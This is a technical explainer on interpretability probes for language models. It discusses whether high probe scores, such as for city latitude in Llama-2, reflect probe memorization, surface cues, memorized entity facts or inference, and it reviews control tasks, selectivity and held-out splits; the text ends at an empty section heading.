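# How to tell whether a probe reads memorized facts about entities or a general concept

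## What a probe score shows and four ways to explain it

A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts a property from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers use probes to find out what information a language model holds about the things in its text, such as the tense of a verb, the truth of a statement, or the location of a city. The method dates back to about 2015. Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers* that the main motive for probing is the opacity of neural networks. People can't interpret the raw activations by reading them, but a probe's score summarizes how well they predict a named property.

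It is less clear what a good score shows. Belinkov found that researchers had taken it to mean that a representation is good, that some piece of information is easy to extract from it, or that the model relies on that information, often without defining the terms. Probing for attributes of entities, or named things, such as the latitude of Oslo, adds another ambiguity. A probe that predicts the latitude of cities might succeed because the model has a general concept of latitude, because the model stored facts about each city separately, or because the probe itself memorized the cities' names.

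### A probe for latitude

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

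*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and saved the activation at the last token of each name. These models process text from left to right, so the last token is the first position where the activation can reflect the whole name. Most names span several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that 97% of them do with the tokenizer of Pythia, another family of models, and that the median is three. At layer 0, before any attention, the activation at the last token of such a name therefore reflects only the final fragment, and later layers have to combine it with the rest of the name.

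For each layer Gurnee and Tegmark then fitted a linear function. If *h* is the activation for a place, such a probe estimates the latitude as *w · h + b*, where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*. The fit looks for the *w* and *b* that minimize

Σ (*yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

over the training places, where *yᵢ* is the true latitude of place *i* and λ sets the penalty on large weights. This is ridge regression, and it is about as simple as a trained readout gets.

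R² is the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. Accuracy, the usual score for classifiers, is the share of items labeled correctly.

On places outside the training set, the coordinate probes reached an R² of 0.88 with the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 with the largest. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw score has no fixed meaning, so these scores need a baseline for comparison. On the same places, a regressor that uses only which short letter sequences occur in a name, and no language model, already reaches 0.61.

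### Four explanations of a high score

Suppose the latitude probe scores 0.9. The probe may have learned the latitudes itself, or it may be reading a cue that correlates with latitude, a latitude the model memorized, or a latitude the model computes as it processes the input.

*Probe memorization.* A probe has 4,096 weights on the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 on the largest, enough to memorize the latitudes of names in its training set, such as 60 degrees north for one and 6 for another. It can do this even if the model represents nothing about latitude, as long as the activations differ from name to name. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, a probe can also score well on ordinary vocabulary by memorizing word identities, and *control tasks*, which give each word a random label, are designed to expose this.

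*Cue reading.* The probe has learned something that carries over to new names, but it is a cue that correlates with latitude, not latitude itself. Spelling is one such cue, as Garg's letter counts show, and word association is another. Barenholtz replaced the model's activations with static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it, and still predicted the coordinates of new places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Many words are associated with northern or southern places, even though no single word states a latitude. Place names from the far south, for example, had embeddings close to those of words like "dengue" and "madagascar".

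Country membership is the most troublesome cue, and Gurnee and Tegmark raised it as an objection to their own result. Suppose the model has a separate yes-or-no direction for each country and no other geographic information. A linear probe can weight each direction by that country's latitude and add them up, which puts every place at the center of its country. The map is then only in the probe's weights, which were learned from the training labels. Barenholtz found that predicting each place's latitude as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than the 0.88 he obtained from Llama-2's activations. So a score of 0.88 is compatible with a model that has no representation of latitude.

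*Entity lookup.* The model may have stored the latitude of Oslo during training, retrieved it on reading the name, and written it into the activation in the same format it uses for every other place. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created a nearly pure case of this. They invented 100,000 people and chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random, so that a name gave no hint of, say, the employer. They trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of all of them, and then trained a nearly linear probe on half of the people. When the model had seen five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, the probe could predict the first token of every attribute with close to 100% accuracy when only the name had appeared in the text. Spelling, association and reasoning can't explain that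 result, because the attributes were random, so the model must have memorized each person individually.

*Inference.* A model can also work a value out from the context or by a rule. If a prompt places an invented village just north of Oslo, a model that knows Oslo's latitude can infer that the village's is near 60 degrees. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this general kind of inference on 11 open-weight models. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, such as family ties or age order, and then asked about a relationship that followed from them. The models could infer a range of unstated relationships, even for novel names, for which they had no stored facts to retrieve. This evidence comes from the models' answers rather than a latitude probe, but it means that inference is a possible explanation whenever the text around a name contains relevant information.

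A model can make inferences from its training text as well as from the prompt. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, give the example of a woman who, according to the training text, grew up in France and writes in French. A model should assume that her native language is French, and a probe for native language would then succeed even though the training text never states it.

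### Where a value comes from and how the model represents it

A probe can read memorized facts and a general concept at once, because "memorized" describes a value's source and "general concept" describes its format. The source may be a stored entry for the entity or a computation. The format may be a concept feature, which is one direction that stands for the same property across many entities and contexts, or it may differ from entity to entity. In entity lookup, the model memorized the values one entity at a time, yet the probe reads them all with a single set of weights, which is what people usually mean by a general or abstract representation.

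The invented biographies show that the format in which a model stores facts can vary while the facts stay the same. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on only one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, it could reproduce the attributes with over 99% accuracy. But a probe placed just after the name scored only about 2% at predicting the employer, against a baseline of 1.5%. The model had tied the employer to the earlier sentences of the biography instead of to the name. Training on varied and shuffled biographies tied the same kind of fact to the name, where a linear probe could read it.

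Mehri and Schütze found a similar separation in ordinary pretrained models. They took relations that a model already knew, such as place to continent, and swapped each answer for an arbitrary word, so that every European place went with "crab". They then fine-tuned the model on some places and tested whether it applied "crab" to other European places. Across 70 relations and eleven models, this generalization was strongly correlated with how well a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning (0.87 to 0.92 within each model). The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how accurately the model recalled the relation, how often its subjects occurred in text, and the size of the relation. Mehri and Schütze did not alter the format of the representations directly, so it remains open whether the format causes the generalization. But two relations that a model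 recalls equally well can differ in how well a probe reads them.

The information a probe reads does not always have a single, clear source. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the city where a person works follows from the employer's headquarters, so a model can store the city with the person or derive it from the company. When the company always came first in the text, the model tended to link the city to the company. To isolate recall, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses synthetic biographies in which no fact follows from any other. Stored facts may also have more structure than a list of separate entries. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that a model that memorizes local facts can arrange its entities in a global geometry, which encodes relationships between entities that never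 occurred together in training. A probe that recovers this geometry is still reading memory.

### Held out from the probe and held out from the model

The standard defense of a probe result is that the probe works on held-out entities, meaning entities absent from its training data. This rules out only memorization by the probe, which was never trained on those entities' labels. A held-out Norwegian town still activates the model's direction for Norway and has a Norwegian-looking name, and its latitude may have appeared many times in the model's training data.

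The probe and the model have separate training sets, so an entity held out from the probe's training set may still be in the model's. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, and Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion tokens of text, which almost certainly included places that prominent. The experiment with 100,000 invented people is a clearer case because the experimenters controlled both training sets. The model was trained on all of the people and the probe on half of them, so the probe's near-perfect accuracy on the other half was compatible with the model having memorized every answer.

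Holding an entity out of the language model's training data is much harder. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) points out that it is difficult to tell which facts a model has seen, because the training data is on the scale of the web and most developers of open-weight models do not release it. One way around this is to train a model from scratch, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. Another is to invent entities, but an invented city has no true latitude to look up, so a test with invented names can show something about inference but little about lookup. The model may also represent invented names as unfamiliar. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained probes to tell real from synthetic entities using the activation at the name, and these probes did best just before the middle layers. If that signal is strong, a probe may fail on invented names because their activations are unlike any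 in its training data, and the failure would then be weak evidence against a general concept.

### Decodable and used

All four explanations concern how a property becomes decodable, meaning that a probe can read it. They don't address whether the model uses the property to produce its output. The probe and the model are trained separately, and Belinkov notes that a good score establishes only a correlation between the activations and the property. Gurnee and Tegmark say the same of their own probes.

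Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can recover information that a model doesn't need for its task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with around 80% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and did about equally well on encoders trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%.

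More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study split the model's activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many. It then removed some of the parts and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing parts that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing parts that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random parts flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the parts were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Still, much of what the probe read had little to do with the model's answers.

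Belinkov concludes that probes support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, much better than they support absolute claims about what a model represents. Going beyond relative claims requires other kinds of tests. The table shows the result to expect from each test if a single explanation fully accounted for the probe's score, although real scores often have several explanations.

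| Test | Probe memorization | Cue reading | Entity lookup | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out entities | Score collapses | Score holds | Score holds for entities the model knows | Score holds |
| Held-out groups, such as a whole country | Score collapses | Score usually drops, because cues like country membership do not carry over | Score holds if the format is the same across groups | Score holds if the context or rule covers the new group |
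| Floor from the text alone | Little contrast: a text-only probe can memorize too | Floor comes close to the probe's score, if the floor includes the cue | Probe clears the floor | Probe clears the floor, unless the text states the answer |
| Entity swap in a fixed context | Prediction follows the name | Prediction follows the cue | Prediction follows the entity | Prediction follows the context |
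| Circuit study of the model | No mechanism for the property | Mechanism for the cue only | Layers retrieve a value at the name | Layers combine other facts into a value |
| Test of a single feature | No feature tracks the property | Feature tracks the cue, such as one country | Feature tracks the property across known entities | Feature tracks the property in new contexts |
| Intervention on the probe's direction | Answers about the property stay the same | Answers stay the same, or shift with the cue | Answers shift, if the model uses the value | Answers shift, if the model uses the value |

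## Checking whether the probe has memorized names

A linear probe can memorize a few thousand names if the language model does nothing more than give each name a different activation. To fit *n* names exactly, the probe has to solve *n* equations,

*w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ*, for *i* = 1 to *n*,

and it has *d* + 1 numbers to adjust: the *d* weights in *w*, plus the intercept *b*. Suppose the activations are in general position, which here means that no vector (*hᵢ*, 1) is a weighted sum of the others. Then the equations have a solution for any labels at all, as long as *n* is at most *d* + 1. For the smallest Llama-2 model *d* is 4,096, so a probe can match 4,097 names to their true latitudes, and it can match them just as well to the same latitudes in shuffled order.

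With more names than that, the fit to random labels gradually gets worse. A probe with no penalty on its weights accounts on average for *d*/(*n* − 1) of the variance in the random training labels, or about 14% for 30,000 names. Gurnee and Tegmark's coordinate probes were trained on tens of thousands of places, so they could memorize little. A probe trained on a few hundred entities can memorize much more, as can a probe with hidden layers, which has many more weights.

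A good fit on the training data therefore means very little. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained neural-network probes on tasks such as naming a country's capital. On the training data, 591 of the probes had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 95% of the time. Only 165 of those 591 did so even half the time on the test data.

A memorized label can raise the test score only if the test set contains the same name, or one that the probe can't distinguish from it. Many datasets contain several examples about each entity, so the same name often appears in both the training and test sets.

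### Lexical memorization in word pairs

Researchers ran into the problem when they trained classifiers to detect hypernymy, the relation between a word and a broader term, such as "cat" and "animal". The classifiers scored well using static embeddings of both words, but Omer Levy and colleagues argued in 2015 that the classifiers had not learned the relation. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) illustrate the argument in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* with training pairs like (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal). A classifier can learn from these that "animal" is usually the broader term, and it will then accept any pair that ends in "animal". Levy called this *lexical memorization*.

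The effect is easy to see in regression predictions. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how far one thing is a type of another, then trained linear models to predict the ratings. People gave (mammal, animal) a 10 and (plant, animal) a 0.13, but ridge regression predicted 7.43 and 7.39.

A linear model can hardly do better, because of the form of its score. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, go through the algebra. If *x* and *y* are the embeddings of the two words, a linear classifier on both computes

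score = *a · x* + *c · y*,

where *a* and *c* are the learned weights. No term combines *x* with *y*, so "animal" adds the same amount to the score whether the other word is "cat" or "sofa". The same holds for a linear probe on any pair of entities, for example one trained to detect whether a city lies in a country.

Levy and colleagues proposed a *lexical split*, in which the training and test sets share no words. Splitting word pairs this way loses many of them, because every pair with one word on each side must be removed. If a share *p* of the vocabulary goes to training and the rest to testing, and words pair up at random, only *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the pairs remain. An even split loses half of them, which is about what Levy and colleagues lost. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan made the validation set disjoint as well, because otherwise memorization improves validation results and leads the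 researcher to choose settings that favor it. Their dataset shrank from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. A dataset with one entity per example avoids this loss, since each example can go to the same side as its entity.

The best classifier that used only embeddings had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.746 on the random split and 0.637 on the lexical split. A stronger model that also used the sentences in which both words occur fell from 0.901 to 0.700. Memorization is one possible reason for these drops, and another is that the lexical split left less than half as much training data. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute the stronger model's drop to overly general patterns such as "X is Y", which also matches "chocolate is a big problem".

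The amount of training data seems to matter. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) repeated the comparison with lexical splits that discarded only about 30% of the pairs and used roughly 90% of the rest for training. This time the scores did not fall sharply. But when they added 139 false pairs made by recombining real ones, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), their best classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision over the 100 top-ranked pairs fell from 0.995 to 0.575.

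It would explain these results if the classifiers had learned a property of single words that carries over to new words. Roller and Erk found direct evidence for this. They listed the vocabulary words closest to the direction that a classifier had learned for broader terms, and very few came from the training data. The contexts closest to that direction were mostly "such as" phrases, as in "animals such as cats". The classifier had learned what kind of word tends to precede "such as". This is cue reading, and a lexical split can't detect it, so probes on pairs also need to be tested on recombined pairs.

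### Control tasks and selectivity

Holding words out is hard in ordinary text, because any two large sets of sentences share most of their common words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead measured how well a probe can memorize. They used part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and kept it the same in every sentence, so "love" might always be an adverb. The model has no information about these tags, so the probe has to recover the word's identity from the activation and memorize its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

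The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural-network probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random tags. Its low selectivity shows that it could have memorized the real tags, not that it did. Since the linear probe does almost as well on the real tags with less capacity to memorize, there is little reason to use the larger one. For cases that do need a neural-network probe, shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during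 training, was the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it mostly did not help.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe there relies on it more. A researcher who compares raw scores across layers to find where a model represents latitude could similarly choose a layer because names are easier to read from it.

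Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran control tasks on 25 models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, and again found linear probes more selective than neural-network ones. Probes for inflection, such as plural or past tense, had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. Probes for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") were very accurate in the early layers but had a selectivity close to zero, probably because learning a separate label for each of many words takes about as much memorizing as the random version of the task. Attributes whose values differ for nearly every entity, such as a company's founder, should behave the same way. Control tasks are more informative about attributes whose values many entities share, like a continent, or that lie on a scale, like a latitude.

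A researcher could build a control task for latitude by shuffling the true latitudes among the cities, keeping each city's false latitude fixed across all its prompts, and training the probe on some prompts and testing it on others. The test prompts have to include cities from the training set. If every test city is new, the probe can't use the latitudes it memorized, so it fails the control task however large its capacity is. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its probes for counting letters need no control task because no word occurs in both training and test. This argument is correct for memorization of whole words.

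A control should assign its random labels to whatever the probe could memorize, which isn't always the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was higher than the second control's by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Similarly, if every prompt gives the country after the city, as in "Bergen,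 Norway", a latitude probe could memorize countries, so its controls should also include one with a random label per country.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnaturally simple because they give each word a fixed random tag. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solver just memorizes each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports conflicting results for a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper then questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

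*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that doesn't require tuning the probe's size. It measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorized labels take many more bits than labels that follow from a simple rule, so the bit count reveals memorization even when accuracy is high.

A probe can be highly selective without reading the property it was trained to predict. For example, a probe for latitude that reads only each city's country would be highly selective, because it would predict true latitudes well and shuffled ones badly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but that conclusion is too strong for entity probes.

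### Comparing seen and unseen words

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures memorization on the real labels, without a random task. The obvious way would be to compare the probe's accuracy on test words that occurred in its training data with its accuracy on those that didn't. But the words that didn't occur are mostly rare, so the comparison would mix up memorization and frequency. The study's procedure makes the two groups comparable:

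1. Split the training sentences at random into halves A and B.
2. Train the probe on A only.
3. Apply it to the test sentences.
4. Count a word as seen if it occurs in A but not in B.
5. Count a word as unseen if it occurs in B but not in A.
6. Compare the accuracy on seen and unseen words, and ignore all others.

Each word was equally likely to be in either group, so apart from sampling noise, higher accuracy on seen words comes from memorization. The study repeated the procedure ten times with new halves and averaged the results.

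It tried this on part-of-speech probes for a Czech–English translation model. With static embeddings, a linear probe's gap fell from 24 points with 50 training sentences to 5 points with 30,000, and a neural-network probe's gap fell from 22 points to 4. With the encoder's contextual activations, where a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, no gap was larger than 4.4 points. With the most training data, the linear probe's gap disappeared, while the neural-network probe's was still 1.6 points.

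Context makes memorization harder because a word's vector changes from sentence to sentence. Entity probes often don't have this variation, since a model given only a name, or a name in a fixed template, produces the same activation for that name every time. The study also concludes that the stronger probe memorizes more, but its results support this only for contextual activations. With static embeddings and 1,000 training sentences, the linear probe had a gap of 14.2 points, compared with 7.9 for the neural network.

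The method's weakness is its bias towards rare words. A word that occurs in *k* training sentences has a probability of about (1/2)ᵏ of ending up entirely in one particular half. For ten sentences that is about one in a thousand, so common words almost never count as seen or unseen. This may be acceptable for grammar, because the study argues that networks treat very common words as special cases. It is a bigger problem for facts about entities, because the measurement leaves out the most famous entities, which are probably the ones the model has stored the most about.

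Researchers who write their own prompts can avoid the bias. They can give every entity the same number of prompts, train the probe on a random half of the entities, and test it on new prompts for both halves. Paris is then as likely as a village to be in the unseen half. The training prompts must not mention entities from the unseen half, even in passing, because activations carry information about earlier words.

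### Duplicates, aliases and shared name parts

A random split can put the same entity in both the training and test sets even when no example occurs twice. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested this with hallucination-detection probes on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A neural-network probe had an AUROC of 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept in the same set, and 0.904 when the questions were split at random. Another method hardly changed, going from 0.908 to 0.917. It scored higher under both splits, but the random split reduced its lead from 0.143 to 0.013. Some of the change may have another cause, because the grouped results came from cross-validation and the random-split results from a single test set.

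Keeping all of an entity's names on the same side of the split requires knowing those names. Identifiers from a database such as Wikidata link "New York City" and "NYC" if the database lists both. Spelling similarity can catch variants missing from the database. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) compares names by their sequences of three to five characters, dividing the number of sequences two names share by the number that occur in either. Names that score 0.8 or above form a group, and the whole group goes to one side. This threshold suits near-identical strings because the study held out spellings, not entities. "New York" and "New York City" score only about 0.5, and "NYC" shares no sequences with either. A researcher holding out entities therefore needs identifiers first and can use spelling similarity as a backup.

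Even good alias lists probably miss some cases. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models identify an entity from a first-person recollection, searched its texts for any listed alias of the answer and removed 25 of 25,161 (about 0.1%). A language model then checked a sample of 500 using a broader definition of leakage and flagged 34 (6.8%) as possibly giving the answer away. The two rates measure different things, but the difference is a good reason to read a sample by hand.

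Different entities can also share parts of their names. "University of Oslo" and "Oslo Airport" have different identifiers but nearly the same latitude, so a probe that memorized one can do well on the other. Garg notes that the strings for New York City places contain borough names and numbers, which alone carry much of the location information. Relatives with the same surname cause a similar problem for a probe that predicts a person's century.

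*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a strict split that groups words by dictionary form, so that "body" and "bodies" stay on the same side, and removes any pair with a word on each side. For entities, a split can similarly group all names that share a distinctive word, such as "Oslo" or a surname, while ignoring common ones like "University" or "New". This will sometimes separate whole regions or families and therefore test more than memorization, so the score is worth reporting both with and without the grouping.

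### Which check to use

Splitting by entity is the right default for most entity probes. It discards no data when each example concerns one entity, and it requires no assumption about the probe's capacity. Each group should include the entity's aliases, and the validation set needs its own entities. The sample size is then the number of test entities, not the number of test examples. Some tasks in *Steerable but Not Decodable* had about 80 test examples, but these came from only ten inputs, each put into eight templates, and ten inputs are too few to distinguish a score of 0.6 from one of 0.7.

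Control tasks are useful when entities have to recur, as in ordinary text, or when the property depends on context, such as whether a sentence portrays a company favorably. They also help with choosing a probe and comparing layers, since names may be easier to identify in some layers than in others. The seen/unseen comparison is better for estimating how many points of a score came from memorization, because it uses the real labels. It can also be run on a dataset that someone else has already split at random, if the activations and labels are available to retrain the probe.

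## Holding out whole groups and kinds of entity

A probe tested on new Norwegian towns may still rely on the other Norwegian towns in its training data, so a stricter test holds out every place in Norway. Gurnee and Tegmark did this for each country in their data, and the results were neither a clear pass nor a clear failure.

### The datasets and the probes

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled three datasets of places and three of entities with dates. The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include towns, natural features and buildings. The US dataset also includes counties, zip codes and colleges, and the New York City dataset includes schools, churches and bridges. The three dated datasets cover historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

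They chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation within the training set. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. The table gives R² on held-out entities at 60% of model depth for the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models.

| Dataset | Entities | R², 7B | R², 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
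| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Neural-network probes with 256 hidden units never beat the linear ones by more than 0.02, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as strong evidence that the information is linearly readable. Prompting the model for the location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. The splits already dealt with some shared names by keeping all the buildings of one complex, and all the works of one creator, on the same side. The results also seem reproducible, since Garg reran the New York City probe on the 7B model and got 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

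### How country membership can pass for a map

Suppose the model has only a yes-or-no feature for each country, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's objection to their own result, and the training data covers Norway, Italy and Kenya, with average latitudes of about 60, 42 and 0 degrees. The probe then computes

latitude = *b* + *w*₁ · (in Norway) + *w*₂ · (in Italy) + *w*₃ · (in Kenya),

where each bracket is 1 or 0. Many combinations of *b* and the weights give the right averages, and a light ridge penalty picks the one with the smallest weights. This is *b* = 34, the average of the three countries, with weights of +26, +8 and −34. On new towns from these countries the probe looks as if it reads latitude.

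The "in Sweden" and "in Uganda" features were 0 for every training place, so putting weight on them would have increased the penalty without improving the fit. The probe therefore gives both a weight of zero and predicts 34 degrees for every place in either country. If the model had a latitude direction instead, the probe could find it from the three training countries and predict about 60 degrees for Sweden and 1 for Uganda.

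The contrast gets weaker if the model also has features for larger regions. Adding "in Europe" and "in Africa" to the same calculation gives *b* = 29.1 and weights of +14.6 for Europe and −14.6 for Africa, with the country weights making up the rest.

| Country | In the training data | True latitude | Prediction from country features | Prediction from country and continent features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
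| Norway | Yes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Italy | Yes | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Kenya | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | No | 60 | 34 | 44 |
| Uganda | No | 1 | 34 | 15 |

The probe now puts Sweden well north of Uganda, although the model still has no representation of latitude.

Membership features work equally well for any coordinate system, because the probe can attach any number to a country. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained probes on the same world places to predict three-dimensional positions on a globe. The average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth. The test used a random split and left out about 7,000 places whose country the model, Llama-3-8B, had failed to name. Both choices favor a probe that reads countries, so the result doesn't rule one out.

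### Results for held-out groups

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the held-out groups by *proximity error*. For each place, this is the share of places that the probe puts closer to that place's true location than it puts the place itself:

proximity error of *i* = share of places *j* with |*ŷⱼ* − *yᵢ*| < |*ŷᵢ* − *yᵢ*|,

where *y* is a true location and *ŷ* a predicted one. Perfect predictions score 0 and random ones 0.5. The measure adjusts for how densely places lie, since a miss of 500 km matters more on the US East Coast than in Siberia.

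They trained one probe per group, leaving that group out, and compared its error on the group with that of the ordinary probe. These are the averages over groups for the 70B model:

| Dataset | Group | Error with the group in training | Error with the group held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
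| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubles, and the larger model is hardly better on held-out countries than the 7B model, which scored 0.170. The error for historical figures barely changes, but that test is fairly easy because the training data usually includes the centuries just before and after the held-out one.

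A score somewhat below 0.5 is weak evidence, because a probe can get one by placing every held-out place in the middle of the map. This does better than random guessing because the middle is never very far from any place. If places lay evenly along a line and the probe predicted all the others correctly, always guessing the midpoint would give an error of 0.375. Real places cluster, so the value for a real dataset will be different and is worth computing. The New York City score of 0.433 is therefore weak evidence for a map of the city, especially as Garg's spelling baseline has an R² of 0.33 there. The world score of 0.164 is stronger evidence.

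Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probes placed the held-out countries. The placements tended to be in the right direction from the center of the training data but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model has learned features for space, and that the probe memorizes how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. They add that the result doesn't fully rule out membership features, which could form a hierarchy that doesn't follow country borders. This caveat matters because, as in the Sweden and Uganda example, continent features alone produce the right direction and the wrong position.

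A formal hierarchy may not be necessary. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish *presence-coding* features, which mark whether something is the case, from *value-coding* features, which carry a number such as a coordinate. They trained a small network to compress records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text. Each feature only marked whether a word was present, but the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle because neighboring months co-occur more often. If country features behave the same way, Sweden's direction overlaps with Norway's, and a probe trained without Sweden will still place it in the north.

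The same study includes an example of true value coding. A network learned to judge the relative direction of pairs of US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver, and a linear probe on its city vectors predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network had to compare coordinates to do this task. Coordinates may also help a language model predict text, but it doesn't have to compare them.

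Barenholtz tested the country objection differently, by subtracting from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from each place's country. A new probe on the remainder had an R² of at most 0.01, down from 0.88. A large drop would be expected even if Llama-2 had a genuine latitude feature, because the subtraction would remove most of that feature too. About 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, so no probe on the remainder could be expected to score much above 0.04. The new probe's ordering of places within countries is more informative. It had a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, whereas country features alone would give no order. Llama-2 therefore has some finer geographic information, either coordinates or membership in smaller regions such as states.

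### Held-out kinds of entity

A model might represent the latitude of cities in one direction and that of lakes in another. A single probe could add the two directions and seem to read one general latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by holding out whole kinds of entity. With the 70B model, the error for world places rose from 0.113 to 0.147, and for historical figures it stayed at 0.149. For entertainment it rose much more, from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation was still high, so the probe kept the works roughly in order but shifted their dates. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the shift to the uneven spread of songs, films and books over time.

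They never held out the kind of entity that made up most of a dataset, such as populated places or songs, so the test shows transfer only from the common kinds to the rarer ones. It also doesn't rule out a probe that adds up country features. Such a probe would place a Norwegian lake and a Norwegian town correctly, because both activate the same "in Norway" feature. Holding out countries alone doesn't test whether cities and lakes share a direction. A stricter test would hold out both, for example by training on cities outside Norway and testing on Norwegian lakes.

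### Probes on fewer dimensions

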